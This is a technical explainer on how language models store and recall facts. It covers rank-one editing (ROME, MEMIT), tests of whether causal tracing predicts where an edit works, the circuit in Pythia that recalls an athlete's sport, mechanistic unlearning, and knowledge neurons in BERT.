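ROME changes only one matrix in the MLP, W, whose columns are the neurons' write vectors. It treats W as the same kind of memory as the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … in the one-layer networks. The key, k, is the vector of neuron activations, and the value, Wk, is the MLP's output.

Suppose that training has already chosen the best possible W for a large set of keys and values. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values, W minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², and setting the derivative to zero gives

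WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should make the same error as small as possible, but must also give the exact output v∗ for the key k∗. Adding this constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. This is convenient, because nobody knows which values a pretrained MLP is supposed to store. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, or

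W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k∗ and requiring the result to be v∗ determines Λ, and the complete edit is

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. The edit moves every neuron's write vector in the same direction, v∗ − Wk∗, by an amount that depends on the neuron.

Three quantities are still missing. To put the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues obtain them as follows:

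- The key k∗ comes from running short random texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model. They record the neuron activations at the last subject token in layer 18 and average them, because the activations depend somewhat on the words before the name.
- The value v∗ comes from gradient descent. With the weights held fixed, they search for an MLP output at that token that makes the model answer "Paris" after the same kind of random text. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains a tower.
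- The matrix C comes from 100,000 vectors of neuron activations, recorded while the model reads Wikipedia articles. These include ordinary words as well as names. Only the proportions of C matter, since multiplying it by a constant cancels out in the formula.

The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card. The formula can be applied to any matrix that turns inputs into outputs, not just one in an MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

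### How an edit reaches other keys

One can do the calculation by hand in two dimensions. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself. The key to edit is k∗ = (1, 0), and its new value is v∗ = (0, 1). Then v∗ − Wk∗ = (−1, 1), C⁻¹k∗ = (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The edit adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the rows of W′ are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1), which is at right angles to it, still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8) now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine similarity with the edited key is 0.6, and its output has moved by 0.6 times (−1, 1). If (1, 0) stood for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another landmark in Seattle, the edit would also have moved the second landmark's output more than halfway from Seattle to Paris.

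The matrix C is meant to limit such damage. Suppose that the Wikipedia sample had contained (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The output for the common key, (0.6, 0.8), would then move by only 0.09 times (−1, 1), to about (0.51, 0.89). But the rarer key (0, 1), which was safe before, would now return about (0.64, 0.36). A rank-one edit responds to keys along a single direction, so it can protect some of them only at the expense of others. C weights keys by how often they occur in the sample, so rare subjects get little protection.

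In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leak in real models. For each pair of facts, they computed the cosine similarity between the residual streams at the last subject token, edited one fact, and recorded how far the model's logits moved on the other. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the rank correlation between similarity and logit movement was 0.909 over 1,000 pairs. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of movements, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be for random pairs. Still, similarity measured before an edit seems to be a good guide to which facts the edit will disturb, including facts on unrelated subjects.

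### Results on CounterFact

Earlier tests of editing measured side effects on randomly chosen facts, where an edit is unlikely to do visible harm. Meng and colleagues built a harder test set, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each record gives a false fact to insert, for example that Gazi University, which is in Ankara, has its headquarters in Glasgow. It also contains two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about similar subjects with the same true answer. One such subject is the Turkish Red Crescent, which the edited model should still place in Ankara. The researchers make each edit separately, starting from the original model.

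The table gives the results of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL as percentages. Efficacy and the paraphrase score measure how often the new object is more probable than the old one. Specificity measures how often the true object remains more probable than the new one for the similar subjects.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
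| Fine-tuning one layer, with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (an auxiliary network predicts the weight change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The unedited model scores above zero on efficacy because it sometimes gave the false object a higher probability than the true one before any edit. ROME lost less than three points of specificity, while the other methods either changed predictions about similar subjects or failed on many rewordings. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 99.9 on efficacy, 99.1 on rewordings and 78.9 on specificity.

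These scores don't measure how much more probable the new object was than the old one. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the gap averaged 98 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 63 on rewordings.

Some effects of an edit appear in longer generated texts but not in the scores. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, so the edit affected more than direct statements of its location. But when Meng and colleagues made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The edit had changed the developer but also damaged the model's information about what Sonic Drift 2 was. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with texts from the limited form of fine-tuning and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but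 less fluent.

An edit also works in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer about which landmark Seattle is famous for, and Meng and colleagues say that changing both takes two edits. CounterFact does not test facts that should follow from the new one, such as which country the university would then be in.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME was a tool for studying how models store facts, and it inserts them one at a time. Each edit slightly disturbs other keys, so making many edits in a row to the same model causes problems. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers.

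Within one layer, MEMIT drops the requirement that new facts must come out exactly. It minimises the squared error on old and new facts together, and the resulting change to the matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R contains the differences between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ is the Wikipedia matrix times a constant that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective and differ mainly in ROME's exact constraint on the new fact. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ the identity, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). The output for the similar key (0.6, 0.8) would also move half as far as before, to (0.3, 1.1).

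MEMIT spreads each edit over layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, the range that causal tracing had pointed to. For each new fact, it first uses gradient descent to find what the residual stream at the last subject token should be after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 gets one sixth of the required change, layer 4 gets one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 gets all of the rest. If every step worked perfectly, each layer would contribute the same amount. After each step, MEMIT runs the facts through the altered model again, because a change in layer 3 also changes the keys in layer 4.

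Meng and colleagues tested this with 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's first choice. MEMIT reached 96.7 percent efficacy and a paraphrase score of 89.7 percent. Accuracy on unrelated facts went from 27.0 percent before editing to 26.6 percent after. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in sequence, efficacy was 21.0 percent and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent.

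MEMIT's advantage shrinks when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a test of single MEMIT edits made in sequence on GPT-J, using 2,000 CounterFact examples. Scores on similar subjects declined steadily, as they did with ROME, although just over a third as many earlier edits were lost. There may also be less disruptive ways to add a single association. Oskin reports that installing one in a spare neuron raised the prediction error on other text by a fortieth as much as a rank-one update did.

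### Tracing does not predict where an edit works

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Tracing effects and edit success both peaked in the middle layers at the last subject token. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, the two should also match for individual facts. A fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at that layer than a fact traced to layer 18.

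Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They calculated each fact's tracing effect by layer, restoring five MLPs at a time, and applied ROME to the fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by dividing the rise in the new object's probability by the largest possible rise. The edits worked even on the many facts whose strongest tracing effects were outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in the first three layers or around layers 16 to 20.

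Hase and colleagues then used linear regression to see what predicts success. The R² of a regression is the share of the variation that it accounts for:

- With only the edited layer as a predictor, R² was 0.947.
- With only the tracing effect, it was 0.016.
- With both, it was 0.948.

Knowing where tracing located a fact therefore added a tenth of a percentage point. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

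One weakness of these figures is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from failures at the last layer, with little variation within any other layer for tracing to predict. They also ran tests with more room for differences, using MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and trying other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across these combinations, the layer accounted for 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

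The connection was strongest in a task that closely imitated tracing, where fine-tuning was used to make the model give the true answer even though noise had corrupted the subject. In this task the tracing effect added about 3 points, which was statistically significant but of little use for choosing a layer. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, zsRE, rewordings and similar subjects, and a different localization method that sets activations to zero.

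### What tracing can still be good for

A simple explanation is that the residual stream is a sum, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute, as the extra neuron did in the example of Ada. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. But they find this puzzling, because swapping the layers of a transformer usually damages it badly, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

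Defenders of tracing can also point to the conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. If so, an edit at layer 6 should work for a fact that the model recalls mainly at layer 18, and the missing correlation is not very surprising. But if edits work throughout the middle layers regardless of where a fact was stored, then a successful edit at layer 18 cannot confirm that the model had stored the fact there.

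Tracing was more useful for choosing the token and the type of component than for choosing the layer. It pointed to the last subject token and to MLPs, and on average ROME works better at that token than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this, though they note that nobody had yet checked the choice of token for individual facts. They conclude that tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact during one run, which is different from finding where a change of weights will alter the answer. Their evidence is limited to short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

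### Whether a successful edit shows location

Researchers often take a successful edit as proof that they found the right place in the model. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument with truthfulness, a much broader property than a single fact. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each of those heads' outputs.

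Wang and Veitch repeated this edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and it worked much worse than on the selected heads. Location may not have been the reason. The vectors came from the same activations used to select the heads, so the method may have been poor at finding good vectors for other heads. They therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, with an objective that makes true answers more probable and false ones less so. With trained edits, the random heads were often just as effective as the selected ones, and about as effective as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer.

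They then restricted the edit to a single head. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 each matched the full fine-tuning when edited alone, and none of the 5 had stood out in the original search. If several unrelated heads can each control the property, successfully editing one of them does not show that the property is located there. The heads selected by the original search kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection with truthfulness that does not show in the text the model writes.

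The result does not transfer directly to ROME, which edits an MLP to change one fact, but ROME also relies on optimization. Gradient descent searches for a vector v∗ that produces the new answer, and it may find one at many places that had no part in the old answer. A successful edit is better evidence that a place had a part in the old answer when researchers make the same effort at other places and do worse there. Meng and colleagues made this comparison across tokens and layers. It supports the importance of the last subject token fairly well. Their averages also favour the middle layers, but the fact-by-fact results of Hase and colleagues leave little reason to think that tracing can pick the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

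### Tracing in models that do not read from left to right

GPT models have an architectural reason to use the last subject token, because it is the first position with access to the whole name. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (June 2026), Park and Jo repeated the tracing in masked diffusion models, where this reason does not apply. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps. Every position can use information from every other, so each token of the subject's name has access to the whole name.

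Park and Jo compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of the same size, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In all four, tracing pointed to the MLPs of the early to middle layers at the last subject token. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with equal confidence. LLaDA is the more convincing case because it was trained from scratch, while Dream began training from Qwen2.5's weights and might have inherited the pattern.

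Park and Jo then edited the diffusion models with MEMIT, 500 facts at a time. Edits worked best at the last subject token, nearly as well at the first, and much worse after the end of the subject's name. Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by trying them out. The best layers only partly overlapped with those that tracing had found, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

The diffusion models also failed on objects several tokens long, for a reason unrelated to location. Nearly all new objects in CounterFact are a single token. On another dataset with longer objects, efficacy in LLaDA fell from 0.92 for one token to 0.27 for four, whereas in Llama 3 it only fell from 0.98 to 0.89. The cause was the way v∗ was calculated. Gradient descent had optimized it to produce the right object when all of the object's positions were blank, but after the first step some of them are already filled in.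 In 33 to 53 percent of cases where the model had predicted every token correctly from blanks, revealing one correct token made it get at least one of the others wrong.

Park and Jo corrected this by including randomly chosen, partly filled objects in the search for v∗. They did not change the edited layers or the formula for the weights, but efficacy for four tokens rose from 0.27 to 0.73 in LLaDA and from 0.34 to 0.80 in Dream.

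## Pythia 2.8B: which sport an athlete plays

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL pointed to MLPs at the last token of the subject, but did not show how the answer gets from there to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed a three-step process. Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed one kind of fact through similar steps in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, and tried to explain it down to single neurons. They found a small circuit that recalls an athlete's sport, but could not explain how its neurons do this.

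### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and a similar set for GPT-J. In their account, early MLPs first add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the prompt's last position. Finally, attention heads in higher layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's last token.

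To find out when information moves, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier ones by setting the attention weights between them to zero in every head. They did this in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, because information can otherwise get through in the layer before. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent and had its effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does, and this held for prompts with different word orders.

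To see what the subject's last token contains, they applied the logit lens there and took the 50 top-scoring tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". They then measured what share of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last token lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30 percent.

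The measure is crude, since a word can appear near a name without being an attribute of the person, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. These problems matter less in the zeroing experiment because it compares scores at the same late layer.

To study the extraction step, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to what each attention layer adds at the last position. In 68 percent of prompts, the top token of at least one layer's attention output was the model's final answer, compared with 31 percent for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention rate from 68 to 30 percent. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads selected it from many other candidates. Giving the heads an earlier version of the subject's vector, from before the MLPs had enriched it, lowered the extraction rate by up to half.

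The heads may also store some facts themselves. In 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. In about a third of prompts, no attention layer produced the answer as its top token, so the three steps describe the typical case rather than every fact.

### Choosing the athletes

In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how the MLPs perform the enrichment. They chose athletes' sports because names are a good test of superposition. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model has to detect the combination. Storing facts about more people also improves its predictions, which favours packing many facts into the same neurons.

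Each prompt gave the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, then continued with "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" or the same phrase with another athlete's name. The model had to predict baseball, basketball or American football, and the golf example would not favour any of the three. From a larger list, the team kept 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model they found that could do this for many athletes.

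The filter may have let in some lucky guesses. If the model had guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it did not know, about 333 guesses would have been right. Requiring 50 percent confidence makes lucky guesses less likely but does not rule them out.

### Simplifying the circuit

The Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect on one chosen receiver and leaves its other effects alone. For each head and MLP at the last position, they swapped in the activation from an athlete in a different sport, but only along the direct path to the logits. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, and these mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name.

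Head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20) mattered most. It copies the sport from the name to the end of the prompt. At the name's last token, it also attends to that same token and writes the sport there in a form that later heads read. The next five heads got much of their effect from reading this output.

L16H20 applies a fixed linear map to whatever it reads. The team built a linear readout, with one score per sport, by multiplying this map by the unembedding vectors for the three sports. This required no training on athletes. When applied to the residual stream at the name's last token in layer 16, the readout identified the right sport for 98 percent of athletes, so it could replace the whole later part of the circuit with little loss of accuracy.

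The same readout was already about 90 percent accurate at layer 6. The later MLPs seem mainly to strengthen a sport that earlier ones have found. Two further simplifications concern the part before the readout:

- The model needs only the name. When the team removed the rest of the prompt, accuracy fell slightly.
- Attention matters for the lookup only in layers 0 and 1, where it brings the parts of the name together. From layer 2 onwards, the team could replace its output with an average.

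The remaining circuit is a stack of MLPs that maps an athlete's name to a sport. The table shows how many athletes it still classified correctly.

| Circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% (by selection) |
| Linear readout at layer 16 | 98% |
| Name only, no attention after layer 1, MLPs up to layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, MLPs up to layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with the MLP in layer 1 also averaged out | 81% |

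For two-token names, the team could also fix the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 at their averages. The input to the lookup is then the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. MLPs 2 to 6 map this sum to the correct sport for about 86 percent of these names.

The simplified circuit fits the sequence that Geva and colleagues found, but the relation plays a smaller role in it because the MLPs add the sport whether or not the prompt asks for it. According to Nanda and colleagues, related work found that the extracting heads also copy the sport when the prompt asks for something else, which suggests that the outputs of several recall routes add up to the answer.

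### Could single neurons recognise a name?

The MLPs have to process the sum of two name vectors nonlinearly, because a linear readout can misclassify names. Such a readout would give each part of a name a basketball score and add the two scores. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both score above zero, the scores of the four parts have a positive sum. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan consist of the same four parts, so at least one of them must also score above zero, even though neither name need belong to a basketball player.

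A neuron can do it by firing only on the combination, like the neuron for "Ada born-in" in the one-layer example. The Google DeepMind team proposed that the model avoids needing a separate neuron for every athlete because each neuron responds to many names and each name activates its own combination of neurons. Under this hypothesis, which they called single-step detokenization, the neurons work in parallel and write all the model's stored facts about the athlete at once. The team tested three predictions of the hypothesis, and the results counted against all three.

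If the neurons work in parallel, MLPs 2 to 6 should not depend on each other's outputs. The team tested this by replacing the signal from one MLP to another with its average, while leaving the signal to the extracting heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when the replaced signal came from MLP 2. This evidence is not decisive, because later MLPs might rely only on MLP 2 transforming every name in the same fixed way.

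The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about one person. The team found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan, including his college, his shirt number and his part in the film Space Jam. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the years of his NBA draft and his Olympic appearance. They tested only one athlete, and other neurons may have compensated for the one whose activation was replaced.

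The last prediction was that the neurons which feed the extracting heads recognise the names themselves. To measure recognition, the team compared a neuron's activation on four groups of names. With invented numbers, suppose it is 5 on Michael Jordan, 2 on other Michaels, 1.5 on other Jordans and 0.5 on everyone else. The measure is

5 − 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2

If the effects of the two names just added up, the activation on Michael Jordan would be 3 and the measure would be zero. A positive value means that the neuron responds to the combination. But the median share of this effect that came from a neuron's own activation function was only about 23 percent. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had done most of the combining. The team made many subjective choices in this analysis and warns against relying on it too heavily, though it says other choices gave similar results.

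### Could the MLPs scramble the name first?

Under the next hypothesis, hash and lookup, the first few MLPs turn each name into a vector nearly at right angles to the vectors of all other names, even names that share a part with it. This step resembles a hash function in computing, whose output looks random even for similar inputs. The following MLPs then map the vectors to facts.

Some results agree with this. Most of the MLPs went 60 to 70 percent of the way to completely breaking the additive pattern in their outputs. The residual stream, which also carries the original sum, rose from about 30 percent after layer 2 to 50 percent after layer 6.

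Pure scrambling should add no information about sports and should treat known and invented names alike, but the team found evidence against both predictions. They trained linear classifiers on 80 percent of the names and tested them on the rest, and accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for invented ones, even in layer 1. The team rejected the strong form of the hypothesis and kept a weaker one, in which early layers mostly scramble but also add some information about the sport. They admit this version is extremely hard to disprove.

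The team did find one neuron with a recognisable role. Neuron 6,045 in layer 5 was more active on baseball players. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, its activation was higher for the baseball player about 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal already present in its input. When the team removed the known signal directions from that input, the neuron still separated the players with a score of 83 percent, so it also seems to contribute something of its own. Even this neuron does not simply represent baseball, because it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links".

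### Why the team stopped

After six to seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues had essentially given up on explaining the lookup neuron by neuron. They suggest that it may have no such explanation. A researcher studying an addition algorithm can look inside a network for intermediate results, such as a carried digit, but memorised facts have none, since knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help with George Brett and baseball. Training can also fit a list of such facts in many ways, and nothing favours one that people can interpret. The team also trained small MLPs to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all the data.

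This is an argument about what to expect, and they do not claim to have proved it. They studied five MLPs of about 10,000 neurons each using 1,500 facts, so many explanations could fit. Some neuron-level results from 2026 are more hopeful. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) see an MLP as naturally a summed key-value memory of the kind described for one-layer networks. This would explain the lookup without requiring individual neurons to have a meaning.

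Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as a large embedding table whose entries are whole names instead of single tokens. Researchers can then study what the entries contain and how later layers use them, much as they already do with token embeddings. Nanda and colleagues count their failure as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering an entire model, but they think useful work is possible without reaching it.

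### Editing the lookup

Knowing which layers perform the lookup may be enough to edit it. A reader of the series suggested retraining MLPs 2 to 6 with one athlete's sport changed, to see which weights moved. Nanda replied that optimization cannot distinguish between changing the old fact and adding a new one that overrides it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of the old fact by asking edited models for it in other ways.

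They used three larger models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To locate the lookup for sports, they trained linear classifiers on each layer and chose the MLPs where accuracy rose fastest, which were in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 of the other two. CounterFact has too many different answers for this method, so for that dataset they used path patching to find the components that act directly on the output, and then the MLPs that feed information to them.

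For comparison, they located components by output tracing, their name for methods that score a component only by its effect on the final answer, such as causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. They then fine-tuned the model to give the new answers, changing only the chosen weights, while also training on other facts and general text to limit damage. They let the lookup and output-tracing methods change the same number of weights.

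All methods did about equally well on the original prompts but differed on multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy on those players, where lower is better, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where higher is better.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
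|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching. The edited model never gave the right sport on the original prompt, but still chose it from a list three times out of four. Training the whole model worked much better than either form of output tracing, so in this experiment training a poorly chosen part of the model was worse than training all of it. Training only the lookup MLPs worked better still, though by a smaller margin.

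The advantage over training the whole model was larger when Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. Models with an edited lookup then beat the other methods by more than 40 percent at choosing the new sport in multiple-choice questions. On CounterFact, these edits also carried over best to multiple-choice questions and generally to paraphrases, but training randomly chosen components gave a better paraphrase score in a test with four batches of edits in sequence.

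Guo and colleagues also used retraining to test whether the edits had only hidden the old facts. They trained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half, since a little training on some hidden facts might bring back the rest. The models recovered as much as 63 percent of the facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup. Edits to the whole model or to random components also resisted retraining fairly well, so again much of the contrast is with output tracing. The test was uninformative on CounterFact, where the models recovered no more than 7 percent after any method.

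After edits guided by output tracing, a linear classifier could still read the old sport in the early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100 percent. After edits to the lookup, it could read the new sport earlier and more consistently. This difference is partly expected, because changing a late layer cannot affect earlier ones. But it explains how the old fact could remain available when the question is worded differently.

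Guo and colleagues argue that output tracing fails because it selects the parts that extract the answer. Their counts support this explanation better for attribution patching than for causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 9 percent of the lookup weights and half of the weights in the extracting heads, while causal tracing selected 36 and 30 percent. The researchers also did not count attention as part of the lookup, although some heads after layer 2 affected how the models represented the sport.

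Like Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues doubt that causal tracing is a good guide to editing. They add that a different way of locating a fact can help, mainly when the test doesn't resemble the prompts used for the edit.

### Recall while the model is still learning

All these circuits come from fully trained models. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed the components that recall facts through the training of OLMo-7B, whose developers published intermediate versions. It used 40 snapshots, from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens of training, and the final model at about 2.7 trillion. Its 160 facts covered ten relations, including which sport an athlete plays, which city a landmark is in and who directed a film.

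The model learned places sooner than names of people. It took 104 billion tokens to first reach 80 percent accuracy on the group of relations mostly about places, and 293 billion to reach it on authors, chief executives and directors. Hakimi and colleagues think this is because the training text contains many more prominent people than places, which makes the right name harder to single out.

For each answer, they traced back from the output and kept the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. This takes much less compute than patching, which would have taken too much for 40 versions of the model, but it measures contributions without testing the effect of removing them. They then sorted the heads by whether each contributed to the text in general, to subjects and answers, to the answers of one relation, or only to the answer of a particular fact.

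The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads with a general role appeared first and had a 95 percent chance of keeping that role from one snapshot to the next. Heads that served only particular facts had a 48 percent chance of keeping their role and a 29 percent chance of becoming inactive. The model could therefore keep giving the right answer while the heads producing it changed, so a circuit traced in one snapshot may not hold in the next.

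Only about a fifth of the heads that served particular facts in either the last snapshot or the final model did so in both. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign of how unstable these heads are, but more than two thirds of the training took place between the two versions, so this comparison needs more care.

The MLPs changed much less, and most kept a general role throughout. This is consistent with a lookup that stays in place while the extracting heads change, but the method could hardly have shown anything else because it treats each layer's MLP as one unit. A unit with thousands of neurons will contribute to almost any text, even if the neurons that recall a particular fact change from one snapshot to the next.

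## Single neurons as places to read and write an association

Nanda and colleagues could not explain the athlete lookup neuron by neuron. Other researchers have been more optimistic about single neurons, beginning with Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021). In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, they claimed that a fact depends on about four neurons. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides of it.

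### Knowledge neurons in BERT

For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons that make "Dublin" more probable:

1. They set one neuron's activation to zero and raised it to its normal value in 20 equal steps. At each step they calculated the gradient, which is how fast the probability of "Dublin" changes with the activation.
2. The neuron's score was the average gradient times its normal activation.
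3. They kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score for that prompt.
4. They repeated this with other wordings, about nine per fact, and kept the neurons that passed in most of them. This was meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording and not the fact.

They found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. This average depends partly on the last threshold, which they adjusted until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

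Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being very active had almost no effect. The 29 percent drop is less impressive than it looks, because Dai and colleagues had selected the neurons for the effect that they then measured. When only one neuron changes, the score in step 2 is roughly the probability with the neuron intact minus the probability with it at zero.

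They also tried to edit facts by changing the neurons' write vectors. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each vector, then added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. In about another 14 percent, a third word replaced the old answer as BERT's first choice.

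To erase a whole relation, the researchers set the write vectors of its 20 most common neurons to zero. For places of birth, this raised BERT's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1 percent. But a perplexity of 1,450 is equivalent to guessing at random among 1,450 words, so BERT predicted birthplaces poorly even before the edit. It predicted citizenship much better, with a perplexity of 28, and the same edit raised that only to 38.

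### Facts or word patterns?

The method works about as well on grammar as on facts, which one would not expect if the neurons it finds store knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. They found two neurons in BERT, one for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron was selected for every plural determiner-noun pair and no singular pair. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as concentrated as facts, and in the same top layers.

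Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "both", "several" and "various" less probable before plural nouns, although these words had not been used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which does not require a plural noun (one can write "scattered rioting") but mostly occurs with one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule. They call what MLPs store "token expression patterns" and deny that it is knowledge.

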